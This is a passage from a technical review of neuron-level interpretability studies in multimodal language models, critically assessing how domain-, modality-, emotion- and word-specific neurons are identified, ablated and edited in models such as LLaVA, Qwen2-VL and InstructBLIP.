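Results vary a lot around the averages. Many country-language pairs have only 100 to 200 test questions, so a single answer can move the score by up to a point. When the team used the contrastive margin to look at individual countries and languages in Qwen2.5-VL, switching off the neurons for Mexico lowered the score on Mexican questions by 6.8 points. Switching off the neurons for Marathi, an Indian language, raised the score on Marathi questions by 4.0 points. The team suggests that removing neurons with misleading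 associations can help a model, but with about 100 questions per group, chance is also a good explanation.

Even within a single benchmark, people in different countries may have photographed different things, so a "Japanese" neuron could be a neuron for food or street signs. But differences in prompt wording are much less likely to explain these results than they are to explain the results of Huo and colleagues.

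The neurons' apparent location also depended on the selection method. In LLaVA-1.6, selecting by entropy yielded neurons mostly from the earliest and latest layers, while selecting by mean difference yielded them mainly from layers 15 to 24. Zhao and colleagues accordingly describe the overall pattern as "early to mid" layers in one place and "mid-to-late" in another. This further weakens the three-stage account, because the rise and fall in Huo and colleagues' counts could partly reflect how entropy selects neurons.

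### Domains that span several datasets

A stronger test of domain specificity would use at least two datasets per domain. If neurons found with one medical dataset also matter for another, question format is less likely to explain their apparent specificity. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test on text-only models, with several tasks for each of four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Switching off the neurons most important for one task disrupted tasks from other domains by 2.5 per cent on average and tasks from the same domain by about ten times as much. The effect was most selective for language neurons, where it disrupted other language tasks by 20.4 per cent and tasks from other domains by less than 0.5 per cent.

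For multimodal models, *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) divides neurons by task instead of visual domain. It selects the most critical 1 per cent of neurons in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL for each of four tasks, including captioning and reading text, and reports that most of the selected neurons are critical for only one task. This is weak evidence that neurons specialise by task, because if the four sets were chosen at random, 98.5 per cent of the selected neurons would still belong to only one set. The paper's ablations, which it compares with ablations of random groups of the same size, are more useful evidence.

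In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating visual domains from datasets, though they study larger units than neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. They examined the vectors that determine this routing in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. For image patches, two medical datasets overlapped substantially, and so did two remote-sensing datasets. Text tokens were grouped more by part of speech than by domain.

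For each image patch, the team counted how many of its nearest neighbours came from the same dataset. Dataset explained the grouping better than colour or position in the image, which rules out those two simple explanations, but this test still treats the dataset as the domain. The team therefore ran another test within one dataset, TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of object. Classes with related meanings shared more experts, even when they looked quite different, such as cats and dogs. The correlation between distance in meaning and shared experts was −0.38, so meaning accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in how many experts pairs of classes share.

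Marsili and colleagues also labeled experts without using any images. The router holds one weight vector for each expert and picks the experts whose vectors best match the token. They multiplied these vectors by the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens, and took the ten highest-scoring words for each expert. They called an expert medical if at least nine of its ten words related to medicine. In layer 18, this method gave 23 medical, 44 mathematical and 34 remote-sensing experts. When they ran the model on six datasets, each group was generally most active on datasets from its domain, although the mathematical group matched less well on text tokens.

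No dataset influenced these labels, so the confound in Huo and colleagues' study cannot have produced them. The result makes it more plausible that multimodal models process different visual domains partly with different components. It does not show that individual neurons specialize by domain in a model like LLaVA, which has no router and sends every token through the same feed-forward network. One could test that by selecting neurons using one medical dataset, then switching them off while the model processes a second medical dataset and satellite images. Switching off random neurons from the same layers would provide a control.

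## Token-level importance scores: neurons specific to a modality

Pooling all the tokens of an input, as the studies of visual domains do, doesn't work for identifying neurons specific to a modality, because the same input contains both image and text. With LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens and a 20-token question, a neuron active on every text token but no image token would have an activation probability of 20/596, or about 3 per cent, and would look almost inactive.

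Scoring each group of tokens separately solves this problem, but attention copies image content into the text positions, so a neuron that is active there may still be responding to the picture. In *MINER*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) separate the tokens by modality and assume that attention mixes them only a little.

### MINER's four stages

MINER sorts the input tokens into text, image, video, audio and special tokens. Special tokens are markers that the model's format adds, such as those that open and close a turn. Huang and colleagues assume that most of the information in each group stays there, and that only a small part relevant to the question moves to other groups.

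To support this, they added up the attention weights on MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short videos, and found much more attention within groups than between them. But such a sum can look this way even when text positions take nearly everything from the image. Suppose 576 image tokens come before 20 text tokens, and each text position spreads its attention evenly over everything it can see. Every position's weights sum to 1, and the image positions can attend only to each other:

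within groups: 576 + 0.4 = 576.4
between groups: 19.6

About 97 per cent of all attention stays within the same group, but 98 per cent of what the text positions receive comes from the image. The scores for text tokens are therefore less reliable than those for image tokens that come first.

**Scoring each neuron.** Let Hᵢ be a neuron's activation at the i-th of the n tokens of one modality. One of MINER's five scores is the activation probability, here counted over these n tokens only. Two others are
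mean = (H₁ + … + Hₙ) / n
maximum = the largest Hᵢ

These scores can disagree completely, as in this example of three neurons and ten image tokens:

| Neuron | Activations | Probability | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 on all ten tokens | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.5 on eight tokens, 0 on two | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| C | 8 on one token, 0 on nine | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |

Each score ranks a different neuron first. Neuron C, which is rarely but strongly active, ranks last by probability and first by maximum. If the one token that activates C shows a licence plate and the question is about the plate, C could be the neuron that matters.

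The other two scores use attention as weights. For an input of T tokens, the first is

Attn-Q = (1/T) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Hⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = softmax over j of Aᵢⱼ

where i runs over all positions, j over the tokens of the modality, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention that position i pays to token j. Attn-K uses the attention that token j pays to position i instead. The idea is to count a neuron's activation more at tokens that are prominent in the model's attention.

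The formula largely defeats this purpose because it applies a second softmax to A, whose values already lie between 0 and 1 after the first. A token that received all of a position's attention therefore weighs only e (about 2.7) times as much as a token that received none, so both scores should be close to the plain mean. The paper's comparison fits this. To two decimals, neurons chosen by Attn-K had the same effect as neurons chosen by the mean under all four selection strategies, and Attn-Q differed under one strategy, by 0.01.

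MINER sums each neuron's scores over all samples and datasets, which gives one number per neuron and modality. Dividing by the token count n keeps video from scoring higher merely because it produces far more tokens than text. Scores based on the maximum activation can still favor video, since the largest of 500 activations tends to exceed the largest of 20.

**Selecting neurons.** There are four ways to choose K neurons from the resulting table:

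- *Uniform* takes the same number for every modality in every layer.
- *LA-MU* takes the same number for every modality, from any layers.
- *LU-MA* takes the same number from every layer, for any modalities.
- *Adaptive* takes the K highest scores wherever they are.

None of these steps compares a neuron's image score with its text score. A neuron that is strongly active on everything will therefore rank high for every modality, and Huang and colleagues mention that such overlap can leave them with fewer than K neurons. A "modality-specific" neuron in MINER is one that is important for a modality, even if it is also important for others. The entropy used for visual domains, by contrast, favours neurons that are active unevenly across domains.

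### Switching off 2 per cent

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two Alibaba models. Qwen2-VL accepts text, images and video, and Qwen2-Audio accepts text and audio. The researchers set the output of the selected neurons, usually about 2 per cent of those in the language model, to zero and measured performance on six datasets. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions without pictures or sound. TextVQA contains questions about writing in photographs. LibriSpeech tests transcription of audiobooks, and VocalSound tests whether the model can distinguish laughter, coughs, sighs and three other sounds. The other two datasets are MSVD-QA and COCO captions.

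Every image or audio dataset also includes text, because the model needs an instruction. For COCO, LibriSpeech and VocalSound, the team used one fixed prompt to keep the influence of text small.

The rows below show which data the team used to choose the neurons, and the columns show how the model then performed. The average for Qwen2-VL includes two more measures of caption quality.

| Qwen2-VL: neurons chosen on | TextVQA | Captions (similarity in meaning) | MMLU | MSVD-QA | Average |
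|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None switched off | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| TextVQA | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| COCO captions | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| MMLU | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| MSVD-QA | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MMLU and MSVD-QA | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| All four | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

| Qwen2-Audio: neurons chosen on | MMLU | LibriSpeech | VocalSound | Average |
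|---|---|---|---|---|
| None switched off | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| MMLU | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| LibriSpeech | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| VocalSound | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The paper's main results are the lowest averages, 0.24 for Qwen2-VL and 0.31 for Qwen2-Audio. Switching off a random 2 per cent of neurons left TextVQA at 0.90, so the method finds neurons that matter much more than most.

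The neurons this method selects depend heavily on the data. Disabling those chosen on MSVD-QA lowered Qwen2-VL's average score to 0.25, but when COCO captions were added to the selection data, the average fell only to 0.50, almost the level of the intact model. Huang and colleagues suggest that COCO's fixed prompt makes the text scores less reliable, whereas the varied questions of MSVD-QA improve them. That may be part of the explanation, but if the model had a stable group of neurons for each modality, more data should identify it better. Instead, disabling the neurons chosen on all four datasets did less damage than disabling those chosen on TextVQA alone.

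Switching off 1 per cent of the neurons had little effect, but switching off 5 per cent nearly destroyed the model's performance.

### Sensitivity to the score

The team also compared ten scores or mixtures of scores under each of the four strategies. The table gives the performance of some of these 40 combinations. Random selection gave 0.89 or 0.90.

| Score | Uniform | LU-MA | LA-MU | Adaptive |
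|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Maximum | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Mean and maximum | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| All five | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Neurons with the highest activation probability were hardly more important than random ones. Huo and colleagues used activation probability to identify domain-specific neurons, so this result fits the small effects they found in LLaVA-NeXT's language model.

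Only three of the 40 combinations brought the score below 0.80. The score of 0.17 looks especially odd, because under the same strategy the mean and the maximum each lowered the score only slightly when used alone (to 0.89 and 0.85), as did their mixture under the other three strategies. If importance were spread evenly over the selected neurons, similar selections should have similar effects. A sudden drop is more likely if performance depends on a few neurons, or a particular combination of them, that only this selection included.

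Most of the neurons MINER selects are in the shallow layers, with a small group in the final ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the modalities mainly converge in the lower layers. The location of high scores is only indirect evidence for this, because a strongly active neuron in layer 3 may not be combining modalities. In the study of cultures, the neurons' apparent location also changed with the selection method.

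They also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar vectors close together. In deeper layers, the audio points extended "tentacles" towards the text points, a pattern the team calls semantic probing. But t-SNE doesn't preserve distances or the shapes of clusters, so confirming this pattern would require a measurement in the original space.

### Are the neurons specific?

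To call a group of neurons specific to images, one needs to know what happens to other tasks without them. Neuropsychologists have a standard for such claims, double dissociation, which they use to infer separate functions from the effects of brain injuries. Applied to a multimodal model, it requires this pattern:

| Neurons switched off | Image task | Text-only task |
|---|---|---|
| Image neurons | much worse | unchanged |
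| Text neurons | unchanged | much worse |

Both rows are needed to show that the neurons are specific to a modality. If switching off image neurons harms captioning but not MMLU, captioning may just be easier to disrupt, and any damage of that size might have had the same effect. The second row rules out this explanation because it shows that other damage can harm the text task without harming the image task.

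The strict pattern is hard to obtain because an image task also includes a written question and answer. A fairer requirement is that disabling text neurons harms the text-only task more than the image task, and disabling image neurons does the opposite. One could also ask for the same fact once by naming a person and once by showing a photograph of them.

MINER's main experiments can't meet either requirement, because they switch off the neurons of all modalities together. The neurons chosen on COCO, for instance, include those selected for the prompt and the special tokens. Where the results allow a comparison, neurons chosen on other data tend to hurt a task more than neurons chosen on the task's own data, the opposite of what modality-specific neurons should do. Neurons chosen on text-only MMLU lowered speech recognition from 0.94 to 0.53, while those chosen on speech lowered it only to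 0.85. In Qwen2-VL, neurons chosen on COCO captions lowered MMLU to 0.52, while those chosen on MMLU lowered it only to 0.59.

Disabling the neurons chosen on audio data also lowered Qwen2-Audio's MMLU score from 0.40 to 0.01. MMLU questions have four options, so a model guessing at random would score about 0.25. A score near zero suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers, probably because it had lost some general ability, such as following the answer format or producing text at all. The drop therefore doesn't show that audio neurons store exam knowledge.

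Huang and colleagues ran one experiment that separated the modalities. They used COCO captions to select neurons for text, special and image tokens, then switched off each group alone and in combination. Captions got worse as they switched off neurons for more modalities, but each addition may also have increased the number of neurons switched off, and they tested only captioning. Attention provides somewhat better evidence. Over 100 samples, switching off one modality's neurons reduced the flow of attention from that modality's tokens to the last position, where the answer begins. The effect seems selective, but it concerns attention weights rather than answers.

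*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies neurons in LLaVA-1.5 by their contribution to an answer, then edits them to change a fact. Editing only the text neurons produced the new fact for 66 per cent of text-only questions and 26 per cent of questions with a picture. Editing only the image neurons produced it for 64 per cent of text-only questions and 89 per cent of questions with a picture, so the image edit carried over to text much better than the text edit carried over to images. This is a partial dissociation, and none of these studies shows a full double dissociation between image neurons and text neurons.

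### Five neurons that every input needs

If a model depends on a few neurons for everything it does, a search for image neurons can find them by accident. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for such neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B. They showed the models 300 photographs of each of ten kinds of object, such as dogs, trains and cups, and always asked for a description of the object. They then scored each neuron by

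importance = average of |∂L/∂a|^α · |a|

where a is the neuron's activation and the derivative measures how much a change in a would change the model's loss. With α = 1 both factors count. For LLaVA they set α to 0, which leaves only the size of the activation.

Using 100 new photographs of each object, the researchers switched off neurons in order of importance until the model collapsed. They counted the model as collapsed when both perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to the expected text, increased at least tenfold in one step and the CLIP score between picture and output fell to 22 or below.

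Switching off five neurons, three in layer 1 and two in layer 30 (counting from zero), made LLaVA collapse. The five neurons were the same for all ten objects. Perplexity rose from between 2 and 3.3 to between 7,000 and 10,000, and the model produced nothing or repeated the same characters. It also collapsed on inputs without a picture. Switching off five random neurons had a negligible effect.

The paper's abstract gives a minimum of four, but that figure refers to the 4,096 outputs of the feed-forward network, which are not neurons in the usual sense. The smallest number of neurons is therefore five, or 0.0014 per cent of the 352,256 in LLaVA's language model.

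InstructBLIP needed far more neurons, between 1,200 and 10,600 depending on the object. Lu and colleagues describe it as more robust, but they ranked its neurons with α = 1 and LLaVA's with α = 0. Both models contain a version of Vicuna-7B, and ranking by activation size alone might have found a few critical neurons in InstructBLIP as well. Lu and colleagues also note that their method finds a sufficient set of neurons, not necessarily the smallest.

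After damage to the visual parts, by contrast, the models still wrote fluently but no longer described the picture. The table gives the share of neurons the team had to switch off before the CLIP score fell to about 22. Perplexity rose at most fivefold.

| Component | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 17–30% | 8–26% |
| Projector | 61–97% | – |
| Q-Former | – | 0.3–1.6% |

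This is half of a double dissociation, and it is between components rather than between neurons inside the language model. A model that loses its visual parts can still write fluently, but one that loses the critical language-model neurons can neither write fluently nor understand images. This is unsurprising, because all image information passes through the visual parts and every word of the answer passes through the language model. The high figure for LLaVA's projector suggests that its neurons are highly redundant, whereas the Q-Former has to pass the whole image through 32 vectors.

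The collapse study shows that random neurons are too weak a control for MINER. A random 2 per cent of LLaVA's language-model neurons, about 7,000, would include all five critical ones with a probability of 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. A method that prefers large activations is much more likely to include them. If it did, deactivating the neurons it selected would severely damage the model, while deactivating the random ones would do almost no damage, even if none of the selected neurons were related to a modality.

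It is uncertain whether this happened in Qwen2-VL. The collapse of the MMLU score in Qwen2-Audio, the steep decline between 1 and 5 per cent and the isolated value of 0.17 all fit the explanation. However, selecting the largest maximum activations under the Adaptive strategy left a score of 0.85, even though one might expect this selection to catch such neurons. Lu and colleagues measured activations just after the first generated token, while MINER measures them over the input, so the two rankings could differ. One test would be to switch off MINER's neurons, restore the ten with the largest activations and check how much performance returns.

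### Visual, text and multimodal neurons

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, do compare each neuron's activity on image and text tokens. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 23,000 COCO photographs with detailed descriptions and kept, for each neuron, the 50 samples that activated it most strongly. They rescaled its activations so that its own maximum became 10 and negative values became 0, and then classified each sample:

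- The sample activates the neuron visually if at least five image tokens exceed 2.
- It activates the neuron textually if at least three text tokens exceed 3.

A neuron's probability of being visual is the share of its 50 samples that activate it visually but not textually. The probabilities for text neurons (activated only textually), multimodal neurons (both) and unknown neurons (neither) are calculated the same way.

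By this rule, 5.4 per cent of the language model's neurons were visual with a probability above 80 per cent, 14.2 per cent were text neurons, 5.5 per cent multimodal and 5.7 per cent unknown. The other 69 per cent had no clear type, so most neurons seem to lie between these categories. The shares also depend on the thresholds. Five of 576 image tokens is less than 1 per cent, while three words are a larger part of a typical description. Because each neuron is scored on its own scale, one that activates weakly can still count as clearly visual.

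One neuron was active on image patches that showed doughnuts and on the pieces of the word "doughnuts". Another was active on zebras in a photograph and on words such as "walking" and "standing". A text neuron was active on the first word of each sentence.

Visual and text neurons were most common in the early and middle layers, and multimodal neurons in the late ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model first processes each modality separately and then combines them, which is hard to reconcile with MINER's conclusion that the modalities converge in the lower layers. A simpler explanation for the late multimodal neurons is that attention has by then moved a lot of image content into the text positions, so even a neuron that detects only visual doughnuts could be active at both image and text positions.

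The team also used GPT-4o to describe neurons automatically. GPT-4o received five of the samples that activated a neuron most strongly, with the activations marked on the image and the words, and wrote one sentence about what the neuron responds to. The team then tested the sentence by using it to predict the neuron's activations on other samples. For images, the segmentation model Grounded SAM 2 marked the region that matched the sentence. For text, GPT-4o rated each word from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, averaged over 800 neurons of each type.

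| Type of neuron | Description from strongest samples | Description from random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 |

These correlations are low. A correlation of 0.24 corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activations, and 0.16 to less than 3 per cent. The test was also fairly easy, because the new samples came from the neuron's 20 strongest and the team chose only neurons with a clear type. For visual neurons, basing the description on the strongest samples instead of random ones improved its score by just 0.02. The prediction step may be partly responsible, since marking a region as 0 or 1 can't reproduce graded activations. Still, a description such as "concept related to lamps" is better read as a guess about a neuron's strongest responses than as an account of its function.

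The team removed only unknown neurons, which have no obvious preference, so the paper doesn't test whether visual neurons matter more for images than text neurons do. Removing 3.2 per cent of all neurons, all of them unknown, lowered accuracy on questions about photographs from 65.6 to 64.1 per cent, while removing as many random neurons lowered it to 62.9 per cent. When 14.6 per cent were removed, accuracy fell to 58.9 per cent for unknown neurons and 54.3 per cent for random ones. Unknown neurons are therefore less important than average, but the model still uses them.

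### Emotion neurons in speech and faces

Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) sorted neurons by emotion rather than modality, but they applied controls that the modality studies lack. In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, they asked three models to repeat a sentence with a different emotion. As with cultures, selecting neurons by contrastive margin or mean difference gave more effective neurons than selecting them by activation probability or entropy. Amplifying the neurons for an emotion in the middle and late layers of the language model made that emotion more recognisable, and listeners preferred the altered speech in 62 per cent of comparisons. Amplifying neurons in the later layers that produce the sound had almost no effect.

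Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, tested whether a model uses the same neurons to recognise an emotion in a voice and in a face. They used the contrastive margin to select 0.5 per cent of the language model's neurons for each of five emotions, once from recordings and once from photographs. Then they switched off the neurons found in one modality while the model worked on the other.

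In Gemma 4 12B, switching off the speech neurons for an emotion lowered recognition of that emotion in faces from 60.5 to 42.4 per cent on average, while recognition of the other emotions stayed at 61.3. Switching off the face neurons for an emotion lowered its recognition in speech from 35.9 to 27.3 per cent, while the other emotions stayed at 36.7. MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B showed the same pattern, with smaller drops of 4 to 7 points. Switching off random neurons changed the scores by about one point at most. The speech results are weakest for MiniCPM-o, which recognised only 27.5 per cent of the emotions to begin with, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

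Anger neurons affect anger and sadness neurons affect sadness, so general damage can't explain the result. This makes it much more convincing evidence of specialisation than a single drop in performance. It is also evidence against a strict division by modality, since a neuron found only from voices can matter for faces. But such a neuron could represent "anger" as an answer rather than as something heard or seen. Both tasks offer the same five emotions as possible answers, and many of the selected neurons are in middle and late layers, where the model may already be choosing among them. The team shuffled the options and asked only for a letter, which rules out neurons that favour a certain word or position, but not neurons that represent the emotion as an answer.

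## Attribution: neurons that turn image content into words

Attribution starts from the model's output, whereas studies of domain and modality start from its input. Researchers take one word the model has written about an image, such as "horse", and estimate how much each neuron contributed to that word.

The neurons described in this section are often called multimodal neurons, a term with an older use. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues used it in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) for units in a CLIP image encoder that respond to a concept both as a picture and as a written word. Such a unit might respond to a photograph of a horse and to a sign with the word "horse" on it, both of which reach the encoder as pixels. CLIP's image encoder produces no text, whereas the neurons in this section belong to language models and can make particular words more likely in the output.

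### Splitting the credit for a word

Schwettmann and colleagues looked for such neurons in the version of LiMBeR that connects BEIT to GPT-J, where they had found no readable words in the image tokens at the input. They gave GPT-J the image tokens followed by "A picture of", let it complete the caption and took the first noun, c. For every neuron at every image patch, they computed

g = z · ∂y_c/∂z

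where z is the neuron's value just before the non-linear function and y_c is the score of the word c before the softmax. The derivative tells how fast the word's score changes with z. If z is 2.0 and the derivative is 0.3, g is 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the word's score should fall by about 0.6 if z were set to zero.

GPT-J has 28 layers of 16,384 neurons, or 458,752 in total. Switching them off one by one would require a separate run of the model for each, whereas a single backward pass gives all the derivatives.

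g is a linear estimate of how much the word's score would fall if a neuron's value went to zero, so it can be wrong when neurons interact. Suppose two neurons each have the value 1, and the word's score is their sum but cannot exceed 1. A small change in either neuron has no effect, so both get g = 0, yet removing both would lower the score from 1 to 0. g can also overcount. If the score is the product of two neurons with values 2 and 3, each gets g = 6, for a total of 12, although the score is only 6. Schwettmann and colleagues accordingly call their measure a rough heuristic.

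### The horse neuron

To find out what a high-scoring neuron contributes, the team multiplied its output weights by the unembedding matrix and listed the tokens with the highest scores. This is the logit lens applied to a neuron's weights instead of a hidden state. Neuron 2019 in layer 14 gave "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden", and in a photograph it was active on the patches that showed a horse.

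Few neurons match an object this closely. For one photograph, the five highest-ranked neurons decoded to words for animals, birds, aircraft, boats and insects. For another, most of the top 20 decoded to words related to vehicles, but the fifth decoded to "herd", "racing" and "horses". Of those 20 entries, 19 come from the same image patch. The object may lie there, or the model may use that patch to collect information from other patches.

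Only about half of the high-scoring neurons passed the team's readability test, which required at least seven of a neuron's top ten tokens to be English words of three or more letters. Some of the rest may be general-purpose. One, whose tokens include "lihood" and "Advertisements", is among the top 20 neurons for five of the seven photographs in the paper's list, so it doesn't seem specific to any one object.

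Other neurons may be unreadable because they act indirectly. A neuron that detects horses may activate further neurons that promote the word "horse", and its own output weights need not resemble that word. Reading the weights as words therefore favours neurons that act directly on the output, and leaving out the unreadable ones may discard part of the mechanism.

On 1,000 photographs, the decoded words had a CLIPScore of 23.43, compared with 21.74 when the team paired them with the wrong photographs and 23.62 for GPT-J's own captions. The drop with the wrong photographs is informative because the kind of vocabulary stays the same. The small gap between the neurons' score and the captions' score means less, because the neurons' score is the best among many word lists, while each photograph has only one caption.

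The team also checked where the neurons were active in the picture. They arranged a neuron's activations in a 14 × 14 grid, enlarged it to the size of the photograph and kept the region above the 95th percentile. They compared this region with an outline people had drawn around the object, using intersection over union (the area the two share divided by the total area they cover). In all 12 object categories they tested, the selected neurons matched the outlines better than random neurons from the same layers. When the team averaged the activations of the top neurons, the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.68 in eight example photographs.

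A neuron that responds to any prominent object could also do well on this test. The team therefore selected a group of neurons for each of ten ImageNet classes and measured their activations on new images from all ten. On average, each group was most active on its own class, which rules out neurons that are simply active on every picture.

### Removing the neurons

The team next switched off the highest-scoring neurons for each photograph and measured how likely the model still was to produce the original noun. With up to 6,400 neurons gone, 1.4 per cent of the total, its probability fell by 80 per cent on average. Removing as many random neurons from the same layers had little effect. One caption changed like this:

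| Neurons removed | Highest-scoring neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a dog with a cat | a dog with a cat |
| 100 | a lion and a zebra | a dog with a cat |
| 400 | a lion and a lioness | a dog with a cat |
| 800 | a tiger and a tiger | a dog with a cat |
| 6,400 | a tiger | a dog with a cat |

The model still writes fluently about animals, whereas LLaVA collapsed after five critical neurons were removed, so general damage to the language model is a less likely explanation here. Other captions drifted further. After 6,400 neurons were removed, "a cake with a message written on it" became "the day".

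However, the team selected the neurons using one noun in one photograph and tested them on the same pair. A stronger experiment would remove the neurons selected for dogs and check whether the model can still name horses. It would also test the word "dog" in a text-only prompt, as a double dissociation requires.

### A score without gradients

Pan and colleagues simplified the attribution and applied it to LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Neuron i adds its activation oᵢ times its output column wᵢ to the hidden state, so its own share of the score of word t, whose unembedding vector is u_t, is

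s = oᵢ · (wᵢ·u_t)

If the activation is 2.0 and the inner product is 0.3, the score is again 0.6, but the 0.3 now depends only on the fixed weights, not on what later layers do with the neuron's output. The score therefore measures the neuron's direct contribution and leaves out any effect that passes through other neurons or attention. It also ignores the normalisation before the unembedding matrix.

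The teams also measured at different positions, which may explain why they found neurons in different layers. Schwettmann and colleagues scored neurons at the image patches, where a neuron can influence the caption only if attention in a later layer carries its contribution to a text position. Most of their top neurons were in layers 5 to 10. Pan and colleagues scored neurons at the last position, where the model is about to produce the word, and found most of them in the higher layers. Both results could hold within one model, with early neurons recognising a horse and late ones making the word "horse" more likely. But the teams studied different models, so the comparison doesn't establish this.

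Pan and colleagues compared the two scores on 1,000 captioned photographs from Flickr. MoverScore and BERTScore measure how similar the noun is to the neurons' top ten decoded tokens. The last row gives the share of the top 100 neurons that recurred in all five photographs with the same noun.

| Measure | LLaVA: gradient score | LLaVA: direct score | InstructBLIP: gradient score | InstructBLIP: direct score |
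|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoverScore | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.663 | 0.706 |
| BERTScore | 0.652 | 0.794 | 0.339 | 0.726 |
| Neurons in common | mostly under 10% | over 20% | mostly under 30% | mostly over 40% |

In LLaVA, the neuron with the highest direct score for a photograph of a church decoded to "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche", while the neuron with the highest gradient score decoded to fragments such as "dex" and "igung".

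These tests favour the direct score because of how it is defined. A neuron can score highly for "church" only if its output column points towards the word "church", so we would expect its decoded tokens to resemble that word. The direct score also includes the same fixed inner product for every photograph of a church, which helps the same neurons recur, while the gradient score has no such term.

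The test of specificity is even weaker. The team took the top neuron for each photograph and compared its average score for ten related concepts with its average for ten random ones. In LLaVA, the averages were 2.333 and 0.014. But the related concepts were those the neuron promotes most strongly, so a higher score for them was almost guaranteed.

Two other checks do not share this problem. When the team shuffled the image tokens before they entered the language model, the top neurons mostly stayed the same. In example pictures, neurons that LLaVA used to write a noun were also active at the patches that showed the object, even though the score is based only on the last position.

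### Changing one word

To test whether the neurons affect the output, Pan and colleagues added random noise to the output weights of the top five neurons for a noun. The original caption was "a tree with many branches and leaves, set against a blue sky". When they added noise to the neurons for "sky", the model wrote a fluent caption about a tree, without mentioning the sky. Adding noise to the neurons for "tree" or "branches" made it write gibberish. Adding noise to five random neurons did not change the caption.

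This control is flawed because randomly chosen neurons are probably much less active than those selected by the direct score. The network multiplies a neuron's output weights by its activation, so noise in the weights of an inactive neuron has no effect. The noise also had a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of several thousand weights, which adds a vector with a length of more than 30 and may be enough to explain the gibberish. Equally active neurons that promote other words would be a better control.

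A targeted edit is more convincing. To replace the word t₀ with t₁, the team changed each selected neuron's output column from w to w′ = w + Δw, choosing Δw by gradient descent on

loss = o · (w′·u₀ − w′·u₁) + β‖Δw‖

where u₀ and u₁ are the unembedding vectors of the two words. The first term falls as the neuron promotes the new word more than the old one, and the second penalises large changes. As printed, however, the loss usually has no useful minimum. For an active neuron with positive o, if o‖u₀ − u₁‖ is larger than β, a bigger change always lowers the loss further. If it is smaller, the best change is none at all. The number and size of the descent steps must therefore determine how large the edit is.

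These neurons influence which noun the model writes. In both models, the team changed "cat" to "monkey" in "a white cat sleeping in a tree" without changing the rest of the sentence. An edit in LLaVA that turned "bird" into "cat" also worked on a second photograph with a bird, and left the description of a river unchanged.

These neurons may have less to do with what the model recognises in the picture. After the edit from "cat" to "clock", InstructBLIP wrote "a white clock sleeping in a tree", changing the noun but still describing an animal. The method also replaces only one token with another, so it cannot handle most names that the tokenizer splits into several tokens.

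### Neurons for writing and drawing

Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, extended attribution to models that also generate images. Their method, NAM, distinguishes neurons that help the model write the word "dog" from those that help it draw a dog. It identifies the second group by its contribution to generating images, not by its response to images in the input.

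For written words, NAM starts from the direct score but keeps it only for the word that the neuron promotes most. For images, it

1. marks the region of the generated picture that shows the dog, so that a lawn in the background does not count
2. estimates how much each component of the language model's final hidden state contributed to that region
3. scores each neuron by its activation times the match between its output column and those contributions

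To catch neurons that act indirectly, NAM also scores neurons by activation alone. It rescales both scores so that each sums to 1 over all neurons, then takes the larger of the two for each neuron. This is a crude correction, because activation doesn't depend on the word. A neuron that is strongly active for everything can rank highly for dogs, ships and apples.

The team used GILL, which joins a language model to the image generator Stable Diffusion, to compare NAM with six other scores. The first column below gives the similarity between the words decoded from the drawing neurons and the captions of the images. The second gives the size of the weight change needed to turn a drawn boy into a girl.

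| Score | Similarity to captions (BERTScore) | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Measured causal effect | 0.245 | 0.726 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.259 | 0.625 |
| Gradient | 0.432 | 0.471 |
| Activation × gradient | 0.453 | 0.502 |
| Activation | 0.597 | 0.390 |
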